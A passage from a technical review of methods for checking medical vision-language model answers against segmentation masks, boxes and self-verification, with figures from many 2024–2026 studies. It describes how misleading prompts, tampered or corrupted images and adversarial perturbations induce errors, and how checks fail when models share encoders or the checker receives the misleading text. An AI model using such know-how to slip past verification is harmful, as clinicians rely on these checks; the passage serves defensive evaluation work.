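With these values, most flags are false when the VLM's error rate is below about 11%. A check that is useful when misleading prompts or tampered images are common could therefore raise mostly false alarms in ordinary use, and staff might learn to dismiss its warnings.

When errors are rare, better specificity helps more than better sensitivity. With 20 wrong answers, raising sensitivity from 0.80 to 1.00 would increase the share of flags that are correct only from 14% to 17%. Raising specificity to 0.98 instead would increase that share to 45%.

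Abstentions reduce the benefit. Suppose the check abstains on 300 of the 1,000 answers, and 20% are wrong both among those 300 and among the rest. Among the 532 answers it accepts, the error rate is still 5.3%. But if the hospital also releases the 300 untested answers without review, 88 of the 832 released answers (10.6%) are wrong.

Hospitals have run similar checks on radiologists' reports, using AI that detects findings. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* (2024), the software disagreed with the report in 5,289 of 25,104 cases, and only 47 of those had a clinically relevant finding that the report had missed. Some disagreements arose because reports used vague phrases such as "known extensive disease", which the software could not match to specific findings. A radiologist reviewed all the disagreements in under five hours, at about three seconds each,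 so false alarms can take little time to review if they are easy to recognize.

*Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli* (2025) reported far fewer false alarms. Software looked for blood clots in the lungs on 1,534 heart CT scans and disagreed with the report on 17. A second reading confirmed clots in 12 of these. Radiologists had missed 10 of them, and the other two were mentioned in the reports but overlooked by the software that read the reports. In both studies, under 1% of scans had missed findings. The main difference was specificity, which was about 79% for the chest X-rays and 99.5% for the heart scans, if the unflagged reports were correct.

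The share of correct flags can also vary within one hospital system. *A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists* (2023) found that 46.0% of flags for emphysema were right, compared with 11.5% for blood clots in the lungs and 5.6% for rib fractures. A hospital would therefore need to measure false alarms separately for each kind of claim and might switch off the check for some kinds.

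## How well localization checks detect unsupported findings

A localization check makes a model mark the evidence for a claim with a mask, a box or a heat map (a picture of which areas most influenced a classifier). Researchers have tested these checks mostly on hallucinations, claims a VLM makes in ordinary use without support in the image, and far less on errors caused by tampering or misleading prompts.

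### Locating a finding that may not exist

In *EviGround-CT*, Li, Ni and Li (2026) tested a system that checks a chest CT report one sentence at a time. A language model with a CT encoder writes the report, and keyword rules pick out the sentences that report one of a fixed set of findings, such as a nodule, an effusion (fluid around the lung) or emphysema. For each of these sentences, a separate 3D segmentation model receives the scan and the whole sentence and predicts a mask.

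A finding counts as supported if its mask has at least 16 voxels and matches a reference mask for the same type of finding. Two masks match if their IoU is at least 0.10 or their centres are no more than 30 mm apart. The reports on 100 held-out scans contained 137 findings of the right types. Of these, 50 counted as supported when the segmentation model received the full sentence, but only 36 did when it received just a category such as "nodule". The full sentence probably helps because it gives the finding's location.

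Some of the other 87 findings may have been true, since the reference masks don't cover every abnormality in the scans. The segmentation model also put its own mask in the right place for only 72.4% of sentences about findings with a reference mask, so it would fail to support more than a quarter of true findings.

A hospital could not apply this rule to a new scan because the scan would have no reference masks. It could only check whether the predicted mask was empty. The study doesn't report how often the model returns an empty mask for a false sentence, and the model was trained only on sentences that described real findings.

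Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that medical segmentation models built on language models typically draw a mask even when the requested target is absent. Their paper, *MedVeriSeg*, adds a separate step to reject such requests.

A model can also learn to reject false descriptions itself. *Seeing is Believing* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents VBackChecker, which does this for everyday photographs. It either draws a mask for a description or rejects the description and explains why. Its training data included 500,000 false descriptions. On 3,000 descriptions written by 18 models, it rejected 64.1% of the false ones and accepted 60.9% of the true ones, an overall accuracy of 62.5%. GPT-4o scored 68.3% without drawing masks.

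GSVA, an earlier model that could also refuse, rejected fewer than 1% of the false descriptions in that test, though it had rejected over 60% of false requests in a test with short, simple descriptions. Radiology sentences are often detailed, so a segmentation model's ability to refuse a one-word request for an absent organ is weak evidence of how it would handle a false sentence from a report.

Song, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Clinical Hallucinations in LVLMs via Counterfactual Visual Grounding Uncertainty*, deal with this problem by asking for two boxes. GPT-4.1-mini lists the structures and lesions that a VLM's answer mentions. A small model, Qwen3-VL-2B tuned on medical images, then draws a box for each one and another box for something that should be elsewhere. If the answer mentions the left kidney, for example, the second box might be for the right kidney. The uncertainty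 score is

U = 1 − (s⁺ − IoU × s⁻),

where s⁺ and s⁻ are the model's confidence in the first and second boxes, and IoU is the overlap between them. The check flags the claim if U is above a set threshold.

In one example, the model boxed a brain tumour with a confidence of 0.839 and found nothing for the alternative, so U was 0.161 and the claim passed. In another, the claim was "a normal right kidney". The model's confidence was 0.536 for the kidney and 0.954 for the alternative, "thoracic cavity". U was 0.815, which implies that the two boxes overlapped with an IoU of about 0.37, even though the kidney and the thoracic cavity are in different parts of the body.

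The test used 1,904 image-report pairs, with reports generated by MedGemma 27B, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast. About half the reports contained errors that the researchers induced with false labels. For comparison, they prompted GPT-5.1 to find the errors without a separate localizer. The percentages below come from the paper's detection rates and precision, pooled over the four models.

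| Check | CT: false reports caught | CT: correct reports flagged | MRI: false reports caught | MRI: correct reports flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two boxes | 62% | 36% | 95% | 8% |
| GPT-5.1 alone | 67% | 43% | 73% | 36% |

The localizer was much better than GPT-5.1 on MRI. On CT the two performed about equally, and neither was very useful. The paper doesn't explain the difference. If only 5% of reports were false, about 38% of the flags on MRI and 8% of those on CT would be correct.

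A localizer's confidence alone can be misleading. When confidence was measured by how closely several sampled boxes agreed, the AUROC was 0.88 with both boxes but 0.36 with only the first. The latter is worse than guessing, because the sampled boxes agreed more closely for false claims than for true ones.

### Covering the evidence and asking again

CoEV, from June 2026, tests whether a claim depends on the part of the image that should support it. In *Hallucination Detection and Correction in Medical VLMs via Counter-Evidence Verification*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) describe the following steps:

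1. Extract the positive findings from the VLM's answer.
2. Use a separate radiology model to locate the region for each finding.
3. Black out that region and have the VLM describe the image again.
4. Treat the finding as ungrounded if it is still in the new description.

CoEV also judges whether each finding is factually correct, and a finding has to pass both tests. The researchers tested it on InternVL3-2B, Qwen2-3B, Lingshu-7B and LLaVA-Med. The average AUROC for detecting hallucinations was 0.61 and 0.59 on two collections of chest X-ray reports, 0.68 on VQA-RAD and 0.74 on another set of X-ray questions. Lingshu-7B's AUROC on one of the report collections was 0.50, the same as guessing.

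Blacking out the region improved detection only slightly. With only the factual test, CoEV caught 50.4% of the hallucinations in one collection of reports, and 74.7% of its flags were correct. Adding the blackout test raised these figures to 50.5% and 77.5%. The paper doesn't explain how CoEV judges factual correctness without a reference answer, although the factual test accounted for most of CoEV's performance. It also defines two of CoEV's four claim categories inconsistently.

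The logic of the blackout test is also weak because experts can sometimes answer correctly when the finding is hidden. In the chest X-ray audit described earlier, two radiologists kept most of their correct answers when the finding was covered, and CoEV would have classed those answers as ungrounded.

### What removing unsupported findings costs

*CheXPoT* (Guo, Ansari and Youssef, 2026) uses a classifier and heat maps instead of masks, and corrects the report automatically. A text tool and GPT-4o-mini split the report into simple statements. A DenseNet-121 classifier predicts which of 14 labels apply to the X-ray, and a heat map gives one representative point for each label. GPT-4.1 then writes code to test the statements against a table of these labels and points, but isn't given the table's values. Finally, GPT-4o-mini rewrites the report to match the results.

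On 4,145 X-rays, the correction raised the share of MedGemma 4B's positive labels that were correct from 19.2% to 46.8%, and the share of true labels that it found from 28.5% to 52.4%. However, 3,210 of the 5,852 true labels were "No Finding". MedGemma found 14.5% of these before the correction and 67.2% after it. Across the other 13 label types, its correct detections fell from about 1,200 to 910, out of 2,642 true labels.

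The table shows approximate counts for three findings, calculated from the paper's precision and recall.

| Finding | True cases | Correctly reported, before | Correctly reported, after | Falsely reported, before | Falsely reported, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 101 | 32 | 15 | 344 | 28 |
| Pleural effusion | 444 | 196 | 99 | 918 | 164 |
| Enlarged heart | 188 | 100 | 66 | 720 | 218 |

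The correction removed most of the false findings, but also about half of the correctly reported pneumothoraces and effusions. Losses of these two findings were similar in reports from LLaVA-Med and MAIRA-2. A missed pneumothorax can be dangerous, so the software should send disputed findings to a person instead of deleting them. Only about 1 in 20 of the removed pneumothorax findings was real, so a reviewer would agree with most of the removals.

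Localization seems to have contributed little to these results. In the paper's worked example, the generated code answered questions about whether findings were present but skipped every question about position. Eight of the 14 labels, including the one for an enlarged heart, also had the same representative point near a corner of the image. CheXPoT therefore mainly compares a VLM with a classifier.

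Software extracted the true labels from radiologists' reports, and the classifier was trained on labels of the same kind. The results may be worse at a hospital with different scanners or reporting habits.

### Letting the model check itself

A check without a separate localizer is easier to run, but it relies on the model to detect its own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage* (May 2026), Jin, Zhao and colleagues had six open VLMs judge answers to questions from five medical datasets. The models were Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma 4 E4B, Phi-4-Multimodal, MedGemma 1.5 4B, Lingshu-7B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B. They accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers when judging them in a new conversation.

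The researchers gave each of the six models the wrong answers from all six, without revealing which model had written them. Even after adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were, a model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if it had produced that answer itself.

Two remedies did little. When a model answered the question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79.0% of the time. Making the models rely more on the image did not separate right answers from wrong ones either. When the team replaced each image with a similar one, 66.4% of the wrong acceptances and 70.4% of the correct ones remained.

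Jin, Zhao and colleagues then designed a stricter procedure called MirageCheck. The model first produces a rival answer without seeing the original, and turns the difference between the two into a neutral question about the image. A fresh copy of the model answers that question without seeing either answer. The original answer stands only if this observation supports it. The table gives averages over all the models and datasets, partly calculated from the published scores. (They put plain self-checking slightly above the 71.0% that the paper reports elsewhere.)

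| Method | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-check | 84% | 73% |
| Answer again and compare | 95% | 90% |
| Describe the image, then judge | 74% | 59% |
| MirageCheck | 62% | 40% |

MirageCheck accepted far fewer wrong answers, but it also rejected 38% of the correct ones. When the models used its verdicts to revise their answers over five rounds, accuracy rose only from 41.2% to 41.3%, while with plain self-checks it fell to 38.6%. Hiding the original answer from the observer makes the check more independent, as it does in a segmentation cross-check, but the observer still shares the model's image encoder and therefore its blind spots.

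*V-Loop* (Jin, Liao and Xia, January 2026) checks a VLM's answer by asking the same VLM a reverse question. In the paper's example, the VLM says that a pneumothorax is in the left upper lung. Another language model then writes the reverse question, "What abnormality is present in the left upper lung?" If the VLM doesn't answer "pneumothorax", V-Loop flags the first answer. The method also adds the attention pattern from the first answer to the second, so that both rely on the same part of the image.

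On open-ended questions from three datasets, V-Loop's AUROC was 0.62 to 0.66 for MedGemma 4B, 0.68 to 0.72 for Lingshu-7B and 0.60 to 0.73 for InternVL3-8B. V-Loop did worse when the test included yes/no questions, which it often can't reverse and has to rephrase instead. For Lingshu-7B on the full VQA-RAD test set, its AUROC was 0.50, which is no better than guessing. The AUROC was also only 0.51 for LLaVA-Med on open-ended questions from another dataset, because a weak model makes mistakes on both the original question and the reversed one.

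CoEV's scores are in a similar range to V-Loop's, so its separate localizer has no obvious advantage. But the two studies used different sets of questions, and nobody has compared these methods with a segmentation check on the same answers. In the closest comparison, by Song and colleagues, the benefit of a localizer depended on the type of scan.

### Denied and omitted findings

A report can also be wrong because it denies or omits a real finding. EviGround-CT discards negated sentences before checking, so it never tests a false "no pleural effusion". CoEV also extracts only positive findings. Either method could therefore raise few flags on a report that missed most of the disease.

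Some systems check statements that a finding is absent. CheXPoT turns "no pneumothorax" into a statement it can test against the classifier's labels. The checker in *Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports*, by Mahmood, Machado-Reyes and colleagues (2025), takes an X-ray and a short phrase that affirms or denies a finding, then returns a bounding box and labels the phrase real or fake. The team trained it on 27 million artificial errors, made by reversing findings, changing their locations or swapping them for others.

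The verdicts were correct 90% to 94% of the time on four datasets. But the errors in this test were also artificial, and a randomly substituted finding may be easier to spot than a plausible mistake by a VLM. On reports from seven real systems, the checker's error scores agreed almost perfectly with scores based on the true findings (a concordance of 0.997). Those scores were averaged over many images, so they don't show whether the checker caught the errors in any particular report.

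Localization checks can't catch a finding that the report omits, because there is no sentence to test. People are also poor at noticing omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a 2026 paper on AI-written clinical notes, cites a study in which physicians caught only a quarter to a third of planted omissions.

To catch omissions, software could run a segmentation model for every finding on a fixed list, regardless of the report's contents, and then compare each mask with the report. For example, it would flag an effusion that the model marked but the report listed as absent or didn't mention.

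The cost is that each item on the list is another chance of a false alarm. If a scan has none of n findings, and the model correctly returns an empty mask for each with probability c, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − cⁿ,

assuming that its errors are independent.

| Specificity for each finding | False alarm on a 12-item list | False alarm on a 69-item list |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 46% | 97% |
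| 99% | 11% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 7% |

Real errors tend to cluster in difficult scans, so fewer scans would have false alarms than the table suggests, but some would have several. Requiring a minimum mask size would also reduce false alarms, but the check would then miss small lesions. Text-prompted models that draw a mask for every request would be useless here because they would flag nearly every item on the list.

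No study seems to have measured the false-alarm rate of a segmentation model used in this way, but two have tried fixed checklists with VLMs. In *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking* (Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026), a VLM filled in a 12-item checklist from a chest X-ray without seeing the report. A second program then used the checklist to judge one sentence from the report.

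Before training, the checks rejected 36% to 49% of correct sentences and barely distinguished them from false ones. After training, a simple rule that compared the sentence with the checklist rejected about 54% of false sentences and 38% of correct ones in a test on new patients. The labels came from reports, not from a radiologist's reading of the images, so some of these apparent errors may be labeling errors.

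The study also shows why a checklist should have an explicit entry for every finding. The VLM often left findings out of its checklist. When a sentence correctly denied one of these findings, Gemma 3 4B accepted it 1% of the time, MedGemma 79% and Phi-4-mini 97%. Evidently, only some of the models took a missing entry to mean that the finding was absent.

Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026), in *RadRef*, use a list of 69 chest findings to score whole reports. For each finding, MedGemma 27B answers two opposite questions, whether the finding is present and whether the chest is free of it. If p and a are the probabilities of "yes" to each, the initial estimate that the finding is present is

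I = (p + 1 − a) / 2.

A model that answers "yes" to every question gets an estimate near 0.5, so its bias isn't counted as evidence. A second vision-language model generates five descriptions of the X-ray, and the estimate is always at least the share of those descriptions that mention the finding.

A report scores I − 0.75 for asserting a finding, 0.25 − I for denying it and 0 for leaving it out. If I is 0.9 for an effusion, asserting it scores 0.15 and denying it scores −0.65. RadRef then weights each finding by its relevance to the reason for the scan and compares the total with the best possible score for that X-ray. The weighting matters because radiologists often leave out trivial findings on purpose.

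In a test on 50 X-rays with four reports each, RadRef agreed with radiologists 70.2% of the time about which of two reports had fewer omissions, excluding ties. The best existing metrics, which needed a radiologist's report for comparison, scored just under 69%. On 100 other X-rays, RadRef's rankings had a correlation of 0.295 with radiologists' rankings, compared with 0.386 between two radiologists.

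These results suggest that a fixed list can reveal omissions. But RadRef ranks reports, so the results don't show how many individual omissions it would catch or how many false alarms it would raise. It also relies on VLMs to read the image, and they may miss the same findings as the VLM that wrote the report.

### Ordinary errors and induced errors

A limited search of arXiv found no study that tested a segmentation check on cases where an artifact, embedded text or a false prompt had misled a VLM. The detection rates above therefore don't show how well such a check would protect a hospital against misleading input.

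Two studies come close to testing a segmentation-based check on errors caused by misleading input. Song and colleagues induced errors with false labels, but they checked the reports with boxes drawn by a VLM. Their test may also favour their method, because the errors and the alternatives it uses to detect them both rely on pairs of things that can't be in the same place. In their skin cancer study, Paul and colleagues misled a VLM with faint false text and tested a check on the same images, but they used the segmentation model only to crop the images.

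Induced errors could be easier to catch than ordinary ones, because a false prompt can't change the mask of a segmentation model that takes only the image. They could also be harder to catch, because misleading text tends to push a VLM towards one particular wrong finding, and an attacker can choose a plausible one. For example, if a skin fold resembles the edge of a pneumothorax, a prompt that suggests a pneumothorax could lead the VLM to an error that the segmentation model is also likely to make.

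Checks that question the same VLM again also raise the problem of whether to keep the misleading text in the prompt. If CoEV keeps the text, a false finding will probably survive the blackout and CoEV will correctly flag it, but a true finding that the text also mentions may survive too and be wrongly flagged. If CoEV removes the text, a false finding may disappear because the text is gone, and CoEV could wrongly conclude that the finding depended on the covered region. V-Loop faces a similar choice, since a model that still has the false claim in its prompt may repeat it when answering the reverse question. These are untested predictions based on how the methods work.

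The missing experiment would be fairly simple for misleading prompts. Researchers would ask a VLM about each image with and without the false text, and identify the errors that occurred only with the false text. They would then report how many of these errors and how many ordinary errors the segmentation check caught, and how often it flagged correct answers. About 250 induced errors would let them measure a detection rate of 80% to within 5 points. The image is the same in both conditions, so a segmentation model that takes no text would need to process it only once. With artifacts, embedded text or perturbations, it would also have to process the altered image.

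## When the segmentation model is wrong too

A segmentation cross-check misses an error when the mask agrees with the VLM's wrong answer. This can happen when the scan is too poor for either model, when the segmentation model draws a mask for something that isn't there, or when it receives the same text that misled the VLM.

### How often both models are wrong

Let V be the event that the VLM's answer is wrong, and M the event that the check misses the error. The share of all answers that are wrong and undetected is

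P(V and M) = P(V) × P(M | V),

where P(M | V) is the share of the VLM's errors that the check misses. If the VLM is wrong 20% of the time and the check misses 20% of those errors, then 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of all answers are undetected errors. Now suppose that on degraded images the VLM is wrong 30% of the time and the check misses half of the errors. The result is 0.30 × 0.50 = 15%. The VLM's error rate has risen by half, but undetected errors have nearly quadrupled.

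These values are illustrative, and a hospital can't calculate P(M | V) from the segmentation model's overall error rate. Suppose both models judge whether a finding is present, and each is wrong on 10% of clear scans and 60% of hard ones.

| Scans | Share of all scans | Each model wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80% | 10% | 1% |
| Hard | 20% | 60% | 36% |
| All | 100% | 20% | 8% |

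In this example, each model is wrong 20% of the time overall, and undetected errors occur in 8% of cases, so the check misses 40% of the VLM's errors. Multiplying the two models' error rates would give only 4% undetected errors. Neither model influences the other, and they fail together more often than that only because the same scans are hard for both.

If a misleading prompt raises the VLM's error rate on clear scans from 10% to 40% and changes nothing else, undetected errors rise from 8% to 10.4% of all answers. But the share of errors that the check misses falls from 40% to about 24%, because many of the new errors are on scans that the segmentation model handles well. A cross-check should therefore help more against false text than against bad images, as long as the false text doesn't reach the segmentation model.

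### Corruptions that harm both kinds of model

The artifacts that lower VLMs' diagnostic accuracy can also make segmentation masks less accurate. *MedFM-Robust*, from May 2026, tests VLMs and segmentation models on 40 simulated corruptions. Twelve are general, such as noise, blur and rotation, and 28 are specific to a type of scan, such as metal streaks in CT. The researchers set five strengths using SSIM, a measure of how similar two images are (1 means identical). The weakest level kept SSIM at 0.90 or above, and the strongest reduced it to between 0.50 and 0.59.

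The segmentation models were MedSAM and SAM-Med2D, both medical versions of SAM. The VLMs were LLaVA-Med, MedGemma, MedGemma 1.5, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers also trained the two MedGemma models to draw boxes around structures.

| Task | Most harmful corruptions |
|---|---|
| Segmentation | Motion artifacts in OCT, light reflections, pixelation |
| Answering questions | Motion blur, Gaussian blur |
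| Drawing boxes | Compression artifacts, Gaussian noise |

Motion and the loss of fine detail therefore harm both segmentation and question answering, with detail lost through pixelation in one case and blur in the other. But the rankings come from different datasets, so they don't show how often the same corrupted scan makes both models fail, which P(M | V) depends on.

On average, the masks degraded much less than the boxes. Segmentation models with all their weights tuned on the task lost 0.025 of IoU, from a clean score of about 0.9. Those tuned with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, lost 0.048. The share of MedGemma's boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5 against the correct box fell from 65.4% to 22.3%, and MedGemma 1.5's share fell from 69.2% to 29.0%. A check that relies on a VLM to draw boxes may therefore be of little use on poor images.

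In question answering, MedGemma's score fell by 3.1 points, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell by 36.1 from a clean score of 67.0%. The Gemini drop is hard to reconcile with the paper's other finding that the worst corruptions lowered scores by only about 8 points, unless that finding excludes Gemini.

The small average loss in segmentation could still come from a few serious failures. If one image in 36 went from an IoU of 0.9 to 0 and the rest stayed the same, the average would fall by 0.025. For a check on whether a lesion is present, that would be much worse than slightly rougher outlines on every image. SAM-type models also usually start from a box or point marking the target, so the scores probably don't show whether they could find it unaided.

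### Training a decoder on damaged images

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RobustMedSAM*, propose a repair that combines two existing models. MedSAM's image encoder has learned from medical images, but mostly clean ones. RobustSAM's mask decoder has learned to cope with corrupted images, but only ordinary photographs. Because both models have the same basic design, the encoder from one can work with the decoder from the other. The training in this study, from April 2026, works as follows:

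1. Take a medical image and make a corrupted copy.
2. Run both through MedSAM's encoder, whose weights stay fixed.
3. Have the decoder draw a mask for each version.
4. Adjust the decoder to make the mask for the corrupted copy more accurate, and to bring its internal features for the two versions closer together.

The training used 35 datasets and 12 types of corruption. The table shows the average Dice score on six of the datasets when each model received three points from inside the correct mask.

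| Model | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| SAM | 0.621 | 0.613 |
| MedSAM | 0.200 | 0.201 |
| RobustMedSAM | 0.620 | 0.719 |

RobustMedSAM did best on the corrupted images, but corruption had lowered SAM's score by only 0.008, so most of the gain must come from better segmentation of medical images in general rather than from handling corruption better. MedSAM scored very low because it was given point prompts but had been trained on boxes. With box prompts, MedSAM scored 0.801 on corrupted images and RobustMedSAM 0.804, so the repair made almost no difference.

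RobustMedSAM also did worse on clean images than on corrupted ones. The training corrected only the masks for corrupted copies, which may have tuned the decoder to corrupted images. On clean breast ultrasound images, the model scored 0.610, compared with 0.717 for plain SAM. A hospital that used RobustMedSAM for every scan could lose accuracy on the clean ones, though the hospital could switch models according to image quality.

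The corruptions were all synthetic, and none of the other models received the same training on them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a version of MedSAM trained on corrupted images would be a fairer comparison. On six datasets that RobustMedSAM had not trained on, its lead over SAM shrank to 0.038 (0.493 against 0.455), and it did poorly on thin blood vessels. The points in these tests also came from the correct mask, which reveals that the target exists, so the results don't measure how well the model would check a claim that a lesion is present.

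Budathoki and Dhakal (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Vision-Language Models in Medical Image Segmentation*, found that adversarial perturbations can mislead segmentation models too.

### Masks for things that are not there

If a VLM wrongly reports a lesion on a perfect image, a text-prompted segmentation model may still draw a mask for it, which will seem to confirm the error.

*MEISSA* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from March 2026 in which Meissa, a tool-using agent with 4 billion parameters, had to determine whether a microscope image of fungal threads and spores showed gastrointestinal tissue. It did not. Meissa used the segmentation model BiomedParse to look for "gastrointestinal tissue" and got back a mask of 121,312 pixels. It took the large area as confirmation and answered "yes". In a similar case, BiomedParse marked 5,192 pixels as "free air" in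 an image that had none, and Meissa again answered incorrectly.

A minimum mask size would not have prevented the first error. When BiomedParse correctly marked pinworms in another image, the mask covered only 21,682 pixels, less than a fifth of the area of the false one. A classifier that refuses requests for absent targets is available for BiomedParse, but in these cases the tool still returned a mask. Chen and colleagues chose the cases as illustrations and don't report how often this happens. (The next section examines how agents come to trust their tools.)

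Tong and colleagues measured the frequency for two other models, MediSee and MedPLIB, using a benchmark of 6,022 requests released with MedVeriSeg in April 2026. The target was present in 3,014 of the images and absent in 3,008, and both models drew a mask every time. When a VLM reports a finding that isn't there, a check based on either model would therefore have P(M | V) = 1, unless it also examined the mask's size or position.

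### Screening the request

MedVeriSeg screens for requests to segment a target that is absent from the image, without retraining the segmentation model. It works with models that, like RadDiagSeg-M, use the vector of a special token from a VLM to guide the mask decoder. The method compares that vector with the vector of each image token to produce a heat map of similarity. The highest values tend to cluster around the target when it is present and scatter when it is absent.

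Three scores describe the pattern:

- Strength is how far the highest values stand out from the typical value.
- Compactness is exp(−d / τ), where d is the average distance of the strong values from their common centre, as a share of the map's diagonal, and τ is a constant. It is close to 1 when the strong values are close together.
- Purity is the share of the strong response that lies in the largest connected region.

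MedVeriSeg accepts a request if all three scores are above their thresholds and rejects it if all three are below. However, the strength score, as the paper defines it, can never be less than 0.5, and its threshold is 0.475. No request could then fall below all three thresholds, so the actual code presumably uses a different formula.

The scores alone are a poor guide. In an early test, they gave the right verdict on only 57 of 101 requests. When they disagree, MedVeriSeg therefore asks a general VLM, by default Qwen3-VL, to judge the original image and the heat map separately. Each source of evidence gives a verdict and a confidence c, which become a value x: 0.5 + 0.5c for "present", 0.5 − 0.5c for "absent" and 0.5 for "uncertain". The VLM also assigns each source a weight w, and the weights add up to 1. The software accepts the request if

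s = Σ wᵢ xᵢ > 0.5.

Suppose the three scores are inconclusive (x = 0.5), the image suggests "absent" with a confidence of 0.8 (x = 0.1), and the heat map suggests "present" with a confidence of 0.4 (x = 0.7). With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, s = 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.21 = 0.36, so MedVeriSeg rejects the request.

| Segmentation model | Real targets accepted | Absent targets rejected |
|---|---|---|
| MediSee alone | 100% | 0% |
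| MediSee with MedVeriSeg | 90.0% | 77.9% |
| MedPLIB alone | 100% | 0% |
| MedPLIB with MedVeriSeg | 83.9% | 72.2% |

MedVeriSeg's overall accuracy with MediSee was 83.9%. On the same task, medical students scored 88.2%, students without medical training scored 42.1%, and Qwen3-VL scored at most 67.1% when given only the image and the request.

This is a large improvement, but MediSee would still draw a mask for about one in five absent targets. MedVeriSeg also rejects some targets that are present. If 5% of a VLM's reported findings were false and MedVeriSeg performed as it did in the benchmark, only about 29% of its rejections would be correct.

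The false requests may also have been easier to reject than a VLM's real mistakes. The software that generated them prioritized targets from distant parts of the body and excluded those likely to appear in that kind of scan. Three clinical experts then corrected errors and replaced the most obvious cases with harder ones. When a VLM wrongly reports a pneumothorax on a chest X-ray, it names a finding that often appears on such scans, so a request to segment it may be harder to reject.

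### Text that changes the mask

Some segmentation models accept a description of the target as well as its name. In *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts*, Nataraj, Das and colleagues (2026) studied what information two such models, MedCLIPSeg and RecLMIS, use from these descriptions. A typical description for a colonoscopy image is "one small pink circle polyp, located in right of the image".

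The size word in the caption was calculated from the correct mask. "Small" means the polyp covers less than 8% of the image, "medium" 8% to 30%, and "large" 30% or more. The caption therefore reveals part of the answer, which the study calls extent leakage. For chest X-rays, annotators wrote a phrase listing the affected parts of the lungs, which has a similar effect.

The study, from November 2026, changed one part of the caption at a time and kept the image fixed. Changing "small" to "medium" roughly doubled the average area MedCLIPSeg marked on colonoscopy images, and changing it to "large" doubled the area again. Keeping only the size word or lung phrase preserved 84% to 98% of the accuracy gained from the full caption on the colonoscopy and chest X-ray sets. Calling the polyp a "rock" made no difference. The model's output depended much more on the stated size than on the name of the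 target.

The caption could also cause the model to miss a lesion. When given each image's correct caption, MedCLIPSeg returned an empty mask for 22 of 681 colonoscopy images that contained a polyp. With the neutral caption "a medical image", it returned no empty masks for these images. On breast ultrasound, the Dice score was 0.857 with the correct caption, 0.717 with the neutral caption and 0.595 with a caption from another image. Some of the ultrasound images had no lesion, but the caption from another image could still describe one.

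A cross-check could fail if the segmentation model's prompt repeats the VLM's error. Suppose a false clinical note leads a VLM to report disease throughout both lungs when only the lower right lung is affected. If the software passes the VLM's description to a segmentation model like MedCLIPSeg, the mask may expand to cover both lungs. The mask would then agree with the VLM's claim because the claim had helped to produce it, and the check would miss the error.

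The cross-check must therefore withhold the user's text and the VLM's description of size and position from the segmentation model. If that model needs a prompt, the software should use the same neutral wording for every scan.

Removing the description at the last moment is not enough, however, if the model has learned to depend on it.

| Dice score | Colonoscopy | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Published MedCLIPSeg, correct caption | 0.772 | 0.834 |
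| Published MedCLIPSeg, neutral caption | 0.632 | 0.602 |
| MedCLIPSeg retrained without descriptions | 0.727 | 0.792 |

The retrained model recovered most of the difference from the image alone. To find the cause, Nataraj and colleagues also retrained the model on captions with only the size word or lung phrase removed. Given the neutral caption, these models beat models trained on full captions by 0.024 on colonoscopy, 0.084 on breast ultrasound and 0.113 on chest X-rays. A model that can get the size from the caption evidently learns less about judging it from the image. A model that was never trained on such captions is therefore the better choice for a cross-check.

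If only the published model is available, users can try to cancel out the size word's effect with software. The study ran MedCLIPSeg with "small", "medium" and "large" on each image, averaged the three results and chose the outline where the average changed most sharply. This raised the colonoscopy score from 0.632 to 0.738, but the researchers picked the rule because it worked well on the same test images.

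These results cover only two models, and RecLMIS was tested only on chest X-rays. Both models were trained on captions that stated the extent of the lesion. A model that takes only the name of a target may be much less sensitive to wording. Nobody tested descriptions written by doctors in ordinary practice.

### Shared encoders and training data

A separate segmentation model can still make the same errors as the vision-language model. If both models use the same image encoder, any detail the encoder loses is missing from both the answer and the mask. An adversarial perturbation computed for that encoder would also affect both.

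Model names can make it hard to spot when a segmentation model shares components with the VLM it checks. MediSee, for example, combines LLaVA-Med with MedSAM. MedSAM's encoder processes the image, but LLaVA-Med produces the vector that determines what the decoder outlines. A hospital that checked LLaVA-Med's answers with MediSee would partly be checking LLaVA-Med against itself. Adding MedVeriSeg would bring in Qwen3-VL, which helps unless the VLM under test is also a Qwen model.

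Models with different designs can still make the same errors if they learned from the same data. If most patients with a pneumothorax in that data already had a chest drain, both the vision-language model and the segmentation model might treat the drain as a sign of pneumothorax and miss untreated cases. Incorrect labels, or a shortage of scans from children or from a particular scanner, could also cause shared errors.

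A second segmentation model does not necessarily solve this problem. An earlier system flagged a mask if it overlapped poorly with one from an independently trained model, but *SERA* (An, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the overlap can still be high if both models make the same error.

A hospital can measure the overlap in errors directly by running the VLM and the check on the same scans with known answers, then counting how many of the VLM's errors the check missed. If the check missed 20 of 100 errors, the 95% confidence interval for P(M | V) would be about 13% to 29%. The hospital would need separate counts for clear and degraded scans, and for ordinary and misleading prompts, because the earlier examples show how much the rate can differ.

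### Checking the mask against the tissue

SERA, from November 2026, checks a mask for errors against measured tissue properties. In CT, each voxel's value indicates how strongly the tissue absorbs X-rays, so fat, fluid and solid organs tend to have different values. If part of a liver mask contains voxels with values typical of fat, the mask may extend beyond the liver. This evidence doesn't depend on another segmentation model's output.

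The system reviews organ masks on CT and MRI scans in three stages:

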